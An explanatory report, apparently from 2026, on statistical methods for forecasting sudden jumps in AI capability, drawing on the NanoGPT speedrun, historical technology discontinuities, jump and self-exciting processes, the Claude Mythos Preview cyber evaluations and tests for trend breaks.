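A longer series of steps comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from a model with 124 million parameters and use eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a fixed loss on text the model hasn't seen. METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The average speedup was about 4.5% per record, but at least one record, which adopted the newly released software library FlexAttention, brought a 30% speedup.

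METR graded each record by how original its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known technique, together gave about a 21-fold speedup, out of a total of 31-fold. Because speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, or 12% of the total on a logarithmic scale. METR also attributed a factor of 6.7 to techniques imported directly from papers or libraries, 3.0 to adapted techniques, and 1.6 to ideas invented for the contest.

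These figures give no evidence that more original records bring larger steps. The one record that METR gives as an example of a breakthrough introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so the minutes it saved in the contest don't fully measure its importance.

METR's analysis doesn't fit a distribution to the steps, but the record times are enough to do so. The natural step size is $s_i = \ln(T_{i-1}/T_i)$, where $T_i$ is the time after record $i$. Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the tail index and the threshold, then checking whether samples simulated from the fitted power law deviate from it as much as the real data do, and finally comparing its likelihood with that of alternatives such as an exponential distribution. The largest tenth of the steps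 would be only about eight observations, which gives a standard error of 0.7 at an index of 2, so the test could probably detect only a very fat tail.

The choice of unit matters here too, though much less. If the log steps were exponential with a mean of 0.045, the speedup factors would have a power-law tail with an index of about 22, but only about one record in four million would at least double the speed.

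The contest also differs from frontier progress in ways that affect the tail. Failed ideas never appear in the record. Contributors can combine several improvements in one submission or spread them over several, which changes the step sizes but not the total progress. The process also changed over time: the first 20 records mostly came from catching up with published research and included one invention, while a third of the later ones were inventions. A technique that saves seconds on a small model may also help a large one much more, or not at all.

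### A few innovations with most of the gain

That last possibility is central to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured how much each of several innovations reduced the computing power needed to reach a given performance. When they removed components one at a time from a small model, they found that most had cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold reduction, less than the 21.7-fold reduction implied by the individual results.

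Unlike the other changes, two had benefits that grew with computing power. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The other was "Chinchilla" scaling, which spends more of a training budget on data and less on model size. When the results are extrapolated to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the transformer gives a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of it, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

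This is much more concentrated than a thin-tailed distribution would normally produce. If eight log gains (roughly the number of innovations in the comparison) came from an exponential distribution, the chance that one made up at least 72% of the total would be about 1 in 900. But the researchers chose which innovations to include, and they knew beforehand that the transformer was important. The transformer also combines several ideas, and splitting it into its components would make the gains look more even.

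The result also depends heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI noted that the experiments in an earlier version stopped at around $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and below $10^{17}$ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concerned training runs of $10^{23}$. It also argued that better data may explain much of the progress, and the study did no experiments on data. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that better-tuned LSTMs might shrink the transformer's advantage.

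An earlier estimate was far lower, though still large for one idea. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to published results and attributed about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains, or nearly two years of progress, to the transformer. The true share may well lie between 20% and 72%, since the two studies measure different things and both have large uncertainties.

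However, a gain that comes mostly from one idea may arrive gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and several hundred-fold at 2023 budgets. Much of the benefit therefore came gradually, as developers built larger models. In a capability index, such an innovation could look like a steeper trend rather than a jump. The concentration of gains in a few innovations is thus only weak evidence that quarterly gains have a fat tail.

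### Where the conditions hold

De Carvalho and Richards (2026) observe in *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* that extreme value theory and AI research both have roots in the 1920s and 1930s but had little contact for nearly a century. The special issue they introduce mostly uses machine learning to study extremes, rather than extreme value theory to study AI.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to a problem that suits it well. A developer can test a model on perhaps a thousand queries before release, but users will send it millions. The developer wants to know how likely the worst of those queries is to produce, say, instructions for making a dangerous chemical, even if no test query did.

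For each test query, they measured the probability $p$ that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They assumed that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, so that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls in a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the worst score among up to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The tail method's predictions of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the normal distribution. More importantly for safety, the tail method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

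The Hill example also used ten observations, and its result was hopeless. Jones and colleagues could do better partly because they fixed the shape at $\xi = 0$ and had only a line to estimate. They could also test that assumption, because they drew queries independently from one source, gave them to a fixed model, and could generate 100,000 more to check the forecast. They did not study what happens when users' queries differ from the test queries. A capability forecaster works with models that keep changing, and cannot rerun 2024 many times to see how large that year's biggest gain might have been.

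### Taleb's argument against point forecasts

Taleb and colleagues argue, more radically, that a single-number forecast of a fat-tailed quantity is meaningless, even if it later turns out to be right. They wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups were publishing such forecasts of deaths.

A forecast of the average relies on the law of large numbers, by which the sample average approaches the true mean as data accumulate. A distribution with a tail index of 1 or below has no finite mean. Just above 1, the mean exists, but the sample average converges too slowly to be of much use. For a power law with an index of 1.13, matching the reliability that 30 observations give under a normal distribution takes about $10^{14}$ observations. As a cautious rule, Taleb and colleagues treat anything with an index of 2.5 or below as unforecastable in practice. One accurate prediction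 is then only weak evidence for a model, although a single extreme event can refute a model under which it was impossible.

In "Tail risk of contagious diseases", Cirillo and Taleb recommend studying the tail itself, as Dutch engineers do when they design dykes for extreme sea levels rather than the average. They estimate that pandemic deaths have a tail index below 1, and the estimate stayed similar when they used random selections of 30 of their 72 pandemics. This stability is not very surprising, since a lower index means a fatter tail and the standard error of Hill's estimator is proportional to the index, which makes a very fat tail easier to recognise than a moderately fat one. For capability gains, even a moderately fat tail, with an index of 2 or 3, would matter a great deal.

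The argument applies only partly to AI forecasts. Medians and other quantiles exist whatever the tail index, so Cotra's median of 24 hours for the December time horizon would be meaningful even if the mean were infinite. Taleb and colleagues reply that probabilities are little use for managing risk, because small errors in them can mean large errors in the expected damage. That objection is good when damage keeps growing with the size of the event, as in a pandemic, but weaker for a safety buffer, where the developer mainly needs to know how often a gain will exceed a fixed level.

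They also quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who agreed that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". But a forecaster who cannot estimate the tail still has to use some distribution, and choosing the normal one treats a thin tail as certain. The forecaster can instead use a weak prior, which gives fatter tails some probability before any data are seen. The table mixes the normal and t-distributions from the earlier quarterly example.

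| Weight on the fat tail | Gain above 12 points | Buffer that fails once in 1,000 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 39,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10% | 1 in 3,200 | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 1 in 670 | 13.2 points |
| 100% | 1 in 340 | 15.7 points |

Giving the fat-tailed component a weight of only 10% makes a 12-point gain about twelve times as likely as under the normal distribution. It also lowers the forecast's score only slightly if the tail is really thin. Under a standard scoring rule, each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. The mixture always gives at least 90% of the normal distribution's density, so its score in any quarter is at most $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ below the normal distribution's. After one extreme gain, the normal distribution's score can be below the mixture's by far more than that.

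The weak prior also lets the forecaster learn quickly from such an event. At a gain of 12 points, the t-distribution's density is about 19 times the normal distribution's. One quarter with that gain would raise the weight on the fat tail from 10% to 68%, but a starting weight of 0% would stay at 0%. Choosing the starting weight is still a judgment. Thirteen quarters of capability scores aren't enough to determine it, so the best available evidence is how often other technologies have jumped.

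## Jump processes and the historical rate of discontinuities

Histories of other technologies mainly show how often jumps happen, so a forecaster using them needs a model with a separate parameter for jump frequency. Merton (1976) built such a model for share prices in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*. He attributed ordinary price movements to a steady flow of minor news, and rare large movements to important news that arrives at random times and usually concerns one company or industry.

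### Merton's model

For a capability index $C$, the model is

$$C(t) = C(0) + \mu t + \sigma W(t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} J_i$$

The drift $\mu$ is the ordinary gain per year, $W(t)$ is continuous random noise whose variance grows in proportion to time, $N(t)$ is the number of jumps up to time $t$, and $J_i$ is the size of jump $i$. Jumps arrive independently of one another at a fixed average rate of $\lambda$ per year, so $N(t)$ has a Poisson distribution. Their sizes are independent draws from a single distribution. (In Merton's version, the logarithm of the share price takes the place of $C$.)

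The chance of at least one jump in $T$ years is

$$P(N(T) \ge 1) = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

At an assumed rate of one jump in ten years, the chance of at least one in the next two years is $1 - e^{-0.2} \approx 18\%$. Jumps larger than $x$ arrive at a rate of $\lambda P(J > x)$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of all jumps and $J$ is the size of a jump. If half of all jumps exceed 10 points, the chance of at least one that large in two years is 9.5%.

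Separating the rate from the size lets a forecaster use different evidence for each. Long histories of other technologies offer some evidence about the rate, while recent AI models are more informative about how many points a jump could add. It also makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree, since two may agree on how often jumps come and differ only on how large they are.

Adding jumps changes the far tail much more than the near one. In the earlier example, the quarterly gain had a mean of 3.9 ECI points and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose that jumps arrive once every ten years on average and that their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 points. They add 0.2 points to the mean quarterly gain, so the mean gain without jumps has to fall to 3.7 to keep the total at 3.9. Merton makes the same correction to the drift.

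| Model of the quarterly gain | 95% VaR | Gain above 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.2 | 1 in 39,000 |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 6.6 | 1 in 340 |
| Normal with rare jumps | 7.3 | 1 in 110 |

A planner could get the same 1-in-110 chance without jumps by raising the standard deviation to about 3.4 points, but the 95% VaR would then be 9.5 points, too high for ordinary quarters. Merton describes a similar problem for people who sell options, which are contracts to trade a share later at a fixed price. Some sellers hedge with the Black–Scholes formula, which assumes that prices never jump. They earn slightly more than they should in quiet periods but lose heavily when a jump comes, and no finite variance in the formula would have protected them from that loss.

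The model's noise term lets the capability index fall, which the frontier never does, so the model describes the underlying state of the technology better than it describes the record. The fixed jump rate $\lambda$ is a stronger assumption and may not hold for AI.

### Estimating a rate from few or no events

If jumps arrive at rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a quiet record leaves reasonably plausible:

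$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Doctors use the same rule for surgical complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends $3/n$ as the upper limit on the risk of a complication that has not happened in $n$ patients, when $n$ is above 30.

If an analyst counts none of the gains in Epoch AI's 13 quarters as a jump, the upper limit is $3/3.25 \approx 0.92$ jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump in the next two years is 84%. If the analyst counts one gain as a jump, perhaps that of September 2024, the limit rises to $4.74/3.25 \approx 1.5$ a year. Lowering the limit to one jump in ten years would take thirty years without a jump.

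An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old one's, though nothing about the new agent suggests it is worse.

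Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior distribution and updates it on the data. Statisticians often choose a "noninformative" prior to avoid influencing the answer, but when no events have been observed, the choice of prior strongly affects it. In the contrast-agent example, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which noninformative prior is used.

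For a rate per year, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, equivalent to having already seen $a$ jumps in $b$ years. After $r$ jumps in $T$ further years, the estimated rate and the chance of at least one jump in the next $h$ years are

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{a+r}{b+T}, \qquad P = 1 - \left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+h}\right)^{a+r}$$

The priors in this table all start from one jump in ten years, but with different confidence.

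| Prior evidence | Estimated rate after 3.25 quiet years | Chance of a jump in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 jumps in 1 year | 0.02 a year | 4% |
| 1 jump in 10 years | 0.08 a year | 13% |
| 10 jumps in 100 years | 0.10 a year | 17% |

Choosing a high rate to be safe can lead a forecaster to underestimate a risk. A screening test for newborns had given about 13,000 correct negatives when Smith's daughter tested positive for a genetic disorder. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the false-positive rate was set at the rule-of-three upper limit, and 5.3% if it was set at the average of the distribution that Winkler and colleagues considered realistic. Likewise, a planner who assumes a high rate of measurement flukes to be cautious will underestimate the chance that the next alarming score is real.

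Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with new equipment that has never failed. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describe methods that borrow data from similar equipment and often give better estimates than a noninformative prior. The equivalent for AI capability is to borrow data from other technologies.

### Jumps in other technologies

The main collection of such cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends. Its researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. According to Discover magazine, they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. They then found measures with historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier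 trend each new data point came. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-defined trend.

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years of progress | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| More than 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, because some affected several trends. The events include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years.

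AI Impacts concluded that large jumps are rare. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. Grace (2020) adds in *Discontinuous progress in history* that these jumps were still more common than she had thought and accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend.

Converting these figures into a rate for AI is hard, partly because the jumps are so large. Ten years of progress at 15.5 ECI points a year is 155 points, more than four times the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A gain of twelve points in half a year might worry a planner, but it would be too small to be counted in the survey. The number of jumps roughly doubles, from 39 to 88, when the threshold falls from 100 years of progress to 10. If the same pattern continued, there would be about 200 jumps of more than one year, but that extrapolates into a range where the historical data are mostly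 noise.

The estimate depends even more on whether the rate is measured per year or per new record. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large robust jump in the next two years is 0.2%. But AI Impacts reports that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and the AI frontier gets about ten new records in two years, which gives 13%. The per-record estimate is probably too high, because historical records often stood for decades while AI sets about five a year, but the per-year estimate may be too low for a field that moves so fast.

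The choice of cases is also open to objection, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The bias may be smaller than it looks, since Grace reports that the team found many jumps where it wasn't looking for them. Some trends covered short periods, so the team may have missed earlier or later jumps.

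Whether past data contain a jump can depend on the trend an analyst fits to them. AI Impacts found 17 jumps in two measures of British warship size when it used linear or exponential trends, but none of them remained when it used a hyperbolic trend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people choose the time window and the measure to fit a story, for example to make the development of nuclear weapons look gradual. A fixed procedure such as AI Impacts' limits this freedom, but an analyst must still choose the type of trend.

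The rate also depends on the type of measure. The 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six trends for a product's overall performance averaged 0.3, none of them large. This suggests that a broad index such as the ECI should jump less often than a measure of one skill, such as breaking into software.

### Google DeepMind's argument for continuity

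*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the historical record to support a central assumption of Google DeepMind's safety plan, that general AI capability will not make large jumps relative to its inputs of computing power, research effort and data. If this holds, developers can test safeguards on today's models and extend them step by step.

Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps in a heavily optimised field should be rare, and cite AI Impacts' survey as evidence that they are. They note that companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI and employ thousands of researchers, who divide the work into many smaller problems. Some of these problems complement one another, so a breakthrough on one helps little until researchers solve the others that limit progress. Other problems are substitutes, and total progress on them is the sum of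 many contributions. Because these contributions are at least partly independent, lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel. Researchers also take the easiest large gains first, so a single insight that produces a jump becomes harder to find.

The claim about substitutes is the same as the argument for diversification in a fund. If $n$ lines of research contribute equally, each with standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$ with every other, the standard deviation of their average is

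$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If progress is the average of a hundred independent lines of research, each with standard deviation $s$, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of $s$. If the lines have a pairwise correlation of only 0.2, it is 46% of $s$, and adding more lines hardly reduces it. How much averaging smooths out jumps therefore depends on how often one advance improves many things at once. The transformer was one such advance. The strong common factor in benchmark scores could reflect others, or it could reflect steady spending on every skill.

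Shah and colleagues accept that a new training method could be a discontinuous improvement. They consider this unlikely, but one of their earlier reasons is the partial independence that is in dispute. A better reply is that general advances can take years to have their full effect, as the transformer did while computing budgets grew.

Bottlenecks can also cause jumps. Suppose a task needs ten skills, nine are at level 10, one is at level 4, and overall performance equals the weakest skill. An advance that raises the weakest skill to 10 raises performance by six levels at once. Grace describes such a case in transatlantic travel. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but this did not affect the crossing record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. In 1919 the first non-stop flight crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, rockets were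 improving faster than planes, so someone tracking both trends could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused. An AI forecaster can predict jumps in the same way by tracking the separate steps of a dangerous task instead of waiting for a model to complete all of them.

For existing models, the evidence mostly suggests that capabilities improve continuously. Shah and colleagues cite research in which, across a tenfold increase in computing power, forecasters could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points, which is still a wide margin for a planner. On single tasks, they found only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. In the two cases they describe, that step was an increase in computing power of about tenfold.

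Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the argument because heavy investment didn't prevent a jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the first bombs were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. However, spending had risen abruptly and physicists had only recently discovered fission, so the case doesn't refute a claim that progress is smooth relative to inputs.

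Others argue that AI is a special case, for example because intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so that whoever finds it would make an enormous leap. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were both strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

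The main limitation for planners is that Shah and colleagues do not claim progress will be smooth in calendar time. They expect that AI able to do expert-level AI research could cause a large jump in calendar time, because research effort would rise sharply. A safety team with a fixed number of staff would experience this as a jump, even if every gain stayed on trend relative to the research effort behind it.

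### When one jump makes the next more likely

Under Merton's assumptions, a jump today says nothing about when the next will come. Earthquakes are different, since each one can trigger aftershocks. The statistician Alan Hawkes described a process of this kind in 1971, and analysts have since used it for clusters of trades and price jumps. In a common version, the arrival rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_{t_i < t} \eta\,\beta\, e^{-\beta (t - t_i)}$$

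Here $\lambda_0$ is the background rate and the $t_i$ are the dates of past events. Each event immediately raises the rate by $\eta\beta$, and this increase decays at rate $\beta$. The branching ratio $\eta$ is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Clusters die out if $\eta$ is below 1, giving a long-run rate of $\lambda_0/(1-\eta)$, but can grow without limit if $\eta$ is above 1.

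Suppose the background rate is one jump in ten years, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1 per year. After a long quiet period, the chance of a jump in the next two years is 18%. Just after a jump, it is 47%. A Poisson process with the same long-run rate would give 33% in both situations, which is too high in the quiet period and too low just after a jump, when the planner most needs a warning.

AI might need such a model because better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. Shah and colleagues describe this feedback using the returns to research, $r$. With a fixed amount of computing power and fully automated research, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because each proportional improvement in software leads to a larger one in the next round. They cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and a median above 1 for four other fields, though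 not significantly so. $r$ is a different quantity from the branching ratio, but both have a critical value of 1, and the data don't show whether AI is above or below it.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive by spring 2026. Because AI progress also depends on computing power, this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If jumps become more frequent in the same proportion, the two-year chance of a jump rises from 18% to 21%. Doubling the overall pace would raise it to 33%. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* relays Tom Cunningham's point that even fully autonomous AI researchers could face diminishing returns.

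There is some historical evidence that jumps cluster. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1986 physicists found a new family of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. The discovery was a 26-year jump in the highest working temperature, and jumps of 140 and 10 years followed in 1987. But not every jump is soon followed by another. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

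AI Impacts counted 88 jumps across 38 trends, but 18 of the trends had none. If the jumps had fallen on the trends at random, only about four would have had none. This clustering may mean that jumps trigger one another, or just that some trends are longer or more erratic than others. The 14 large robust jumps show no clustering. 26 trends had none of them and two had more than one, about as many as we would expect at random.

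### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is already raising the rate of discovery, public records should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery in three fields around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in cybersecurity. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. At the 2025 rate, it would have disclosed three or four by then, so a fixed-rate Poisson process cannot plausibly account for this increase. The figure for curl, a tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. But in one database, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited grew by only 10% in the first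 half of 2026, compared with 45% for all vulnerabilities.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main public archive of papers almost doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, one of them through a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

None of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear change of pace. The seven include the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the speed of Gurobi's optimisation software. The NanoGPT speedrun had five contributions credited to AI, which accounted for a fairly small share of its progress.

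Self-exciting jumps in AI capability should appear first in the field of algorithms, so this result is evidence against strong feedback up to mid-2026. The evidence is weak because AI companies have good reason to keep algorithmic discoveries secret. METR suggests several other explanations for the differences between fields, including how much people spend on AI searches in each. A surge in spending raises the number of discoveries without any discovery triggering the next, so counts alone cannot show whether spending or feedback caused an increase.

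### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this claim against the public evidence two months later. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, into a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

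Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that several comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up, especially in simulated attacks with many stages, though the field was already improving fast.

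The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl's code, which several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

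The significance of the seven-month lead depends on the trend it is measured against. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from every eight. Seven months of progress at the faster pace equals fourteen at the slower one. Both are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires, so its survey would not record Mythos Preview as a jump. Wiblin adds in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that progress along a straight trend line can still bring a huge jump in practical effects.

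Todd sets out several explanations for the model's lead, which is mainly in agentic and coding tasks. The lead could be a fluke. If analysts watch ten separate skills, and each has a 5% chance of an equally striking result, there is a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic could also have been catching up with its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports Ramez Naam's calculation that Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but only moved the company from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead, though Ryan Greenblatt questions the analysis. Catching up is a weaker explanation for Epoch AI's result, which compares Mythos Preview with models from several companies.

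Another possibility is an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. That would be a real jump in capability over time, but not relative to inputs, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months. Finally, the model may have learned general skills that make further progress faster, or AI may have greatly sped up Anthropic's research. Todd thought these last two explanations less plausible than a fluke, catching up or a large training run, but couldn't rule them out.

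Later results can help distinguish between the explanations. Todd used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which showed six months of progress in two months, to estimate that Mythos should complete six-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's test. *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, by the security company Flare, gives METR's result as three hours. That is evidence against a broad acceleration in agentic skills, but only weak evidence about exploits. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. This fits a single jump or a large training run better than a lasting change of pace, though the evidence comes from only one successor.

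Even one ambiguous event has a large effect on the estimated rate. A planner might apply the prior of one jump in ten years to hacking ability over 3.25 years. The chance of a jump in the next two years is then 13% if Mythos Preview was not a jump and 25% if it was. A planner who considers both equally likely should use about 19%, or more with self-excitation.

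## Changes of regime and the trend breaks of 2024 to 2026

Value-at-risk, tail indices and jump rates all describe a process whose statistical properties stay the same. Economists call a period of such stability a regime. Suppose a central bank fixes its exchange rate for three years. Daily returns stay close to zero, and so does the value-at-risk. If the bank then abandons the fixed rate, the currency may lose a fifth of its value in a day, and a risk desk could not have estimated the probability of that from the three years of returns.

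AI progress changes regime less abruptly, but a risk model fitted to the old pace still fails, as the annual VaR for mid-2024 did. Before reasoning models, the pace was about 1.5 ECI points a quarter, which would make the quarterly 95% VaR in the earlier example 4.8 points. At the later pace of 3.9 points a quarter, gains would exceed 4.8 points in about one quarter out of three instead of one in twenty.

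A longer record can make forecasts worse if it spans two regimes, and it can make a thin tail look fat. Suppose that gains are normally distributed around a steady average, with a standard deviation of 1 point in 80% of quarters and 3 points in the other 20%. Over the whole record the standard deviation is 1.6, and gains at least four standard deviations above average occur about once in 320 quarters. A fat-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom gives the same frequency, although neither regime has a fat tail. An analyst who knew the current regime would put the chance of such a gain at 1 in 63 in the volatile regime and almost zero in the calm one.

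### Finding a break

The simplest method fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown date $\tau$:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau) + e_t$$

The old pace is $b$, the new pace is $b + c$, and $e_t$ is the error. The analyst fits the model at every plausible break date and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Because the two lines have to meet, this method can mistake a jump for a faster pace. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year, one model adds a jump of $J$ points, and the old pace then resumes. If a long earlier record fixes the first line and the break falls at the last reading before the jump, the second line overstates the quarterly pace after $n$ further readings by

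$$\frac{3J}{2n+1}$$

A jump of 6 points makes progress appear 2.3 times as fast after one year and still 1.5 times as fast after three, although the pace never changed. Adding a separate term for a jump at $\tau$ solves the problem but requires estimating one more parameter.

Extra parameters always improve the fit to past data, so analysts charge for them. A common charge is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

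$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n$$

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, $n$ the number of observations and $k$ the number of parameters. The model with the lowest value wins. A break adds two parameters, its date and the change of slope. With the 18 frontier records in the ECI data, it must therefore cut the squared error by at least 27% to be worth including. With the 13 models in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, it must cut it by 33%.

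A test for a break needs a higher threshold if the analyst searched for the date. If the analyst names the date in advance, a standard test compares the errors with and without a break there, and a statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. An analyst who searches picks the date where noise looks most like a break, so chance produces values above 3.84 more often. The usual theory also assumes that every parameter has a true value, but a break that never happened has no true date. For a shift in the average of a long, otherwise stable series, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that the statistic at the best date in the middle 70% of the record must exceed about 8.7 to be significant at the 5% level. For a short record of AI models, it is safer to simulate many series with no break, run the whole search on each, and count how often it finds one.

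Planners face a further complication because they want to notice a break while it is happening. If they repeat a test every time a company releases a model, they get a new chance of a false alarm each time. Quality engineers use a running total for this purpose, called a CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - m)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest gain and $m$ is halfway between the old pace and the pace worth detecting, so paces of 1.5 and 3.9 points a quarter give an $m$ of 2.7. The total falls towards zero in ordinary quarters and rises during a run of large gains, triggering an alarm if it passes a set limit. For Epoch AI's quarterly gains, the total is zero until March 2024, then 0.8 in June, 4.7 in September and 8.0 in December.

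A limit of 4 points would have given an alarm at the end of September 2024. If gains are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, this limit causes a false alarm about once in 14 years and takes about a year on average to detect the faster pace. A limit of 6 points causes a false alarm about once in 50 years but takes 17 months on average to detect the change. The alarm would have come sooner than average in 2024 because the first gains of the new regime were unusually large. The alarm also depends on knowing both the old and the new pace, which nobody did then.

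Markov-switching models, which James Hamilton brought into economics in 1989, estimate the probability of each regime instead of waiting for a limit. They assume that the process moves between a few regimes with fixed probabilities. Suppose the slow and fast regimes have the two paces above, and the chance of switching is 5% a quarter in either direction. If $P$ is last quarter's probability of the fast regime, the probability before seeing the new gain is $p = 0.95P + 0.05(1-P)$. After a gain of $x$ it becomes

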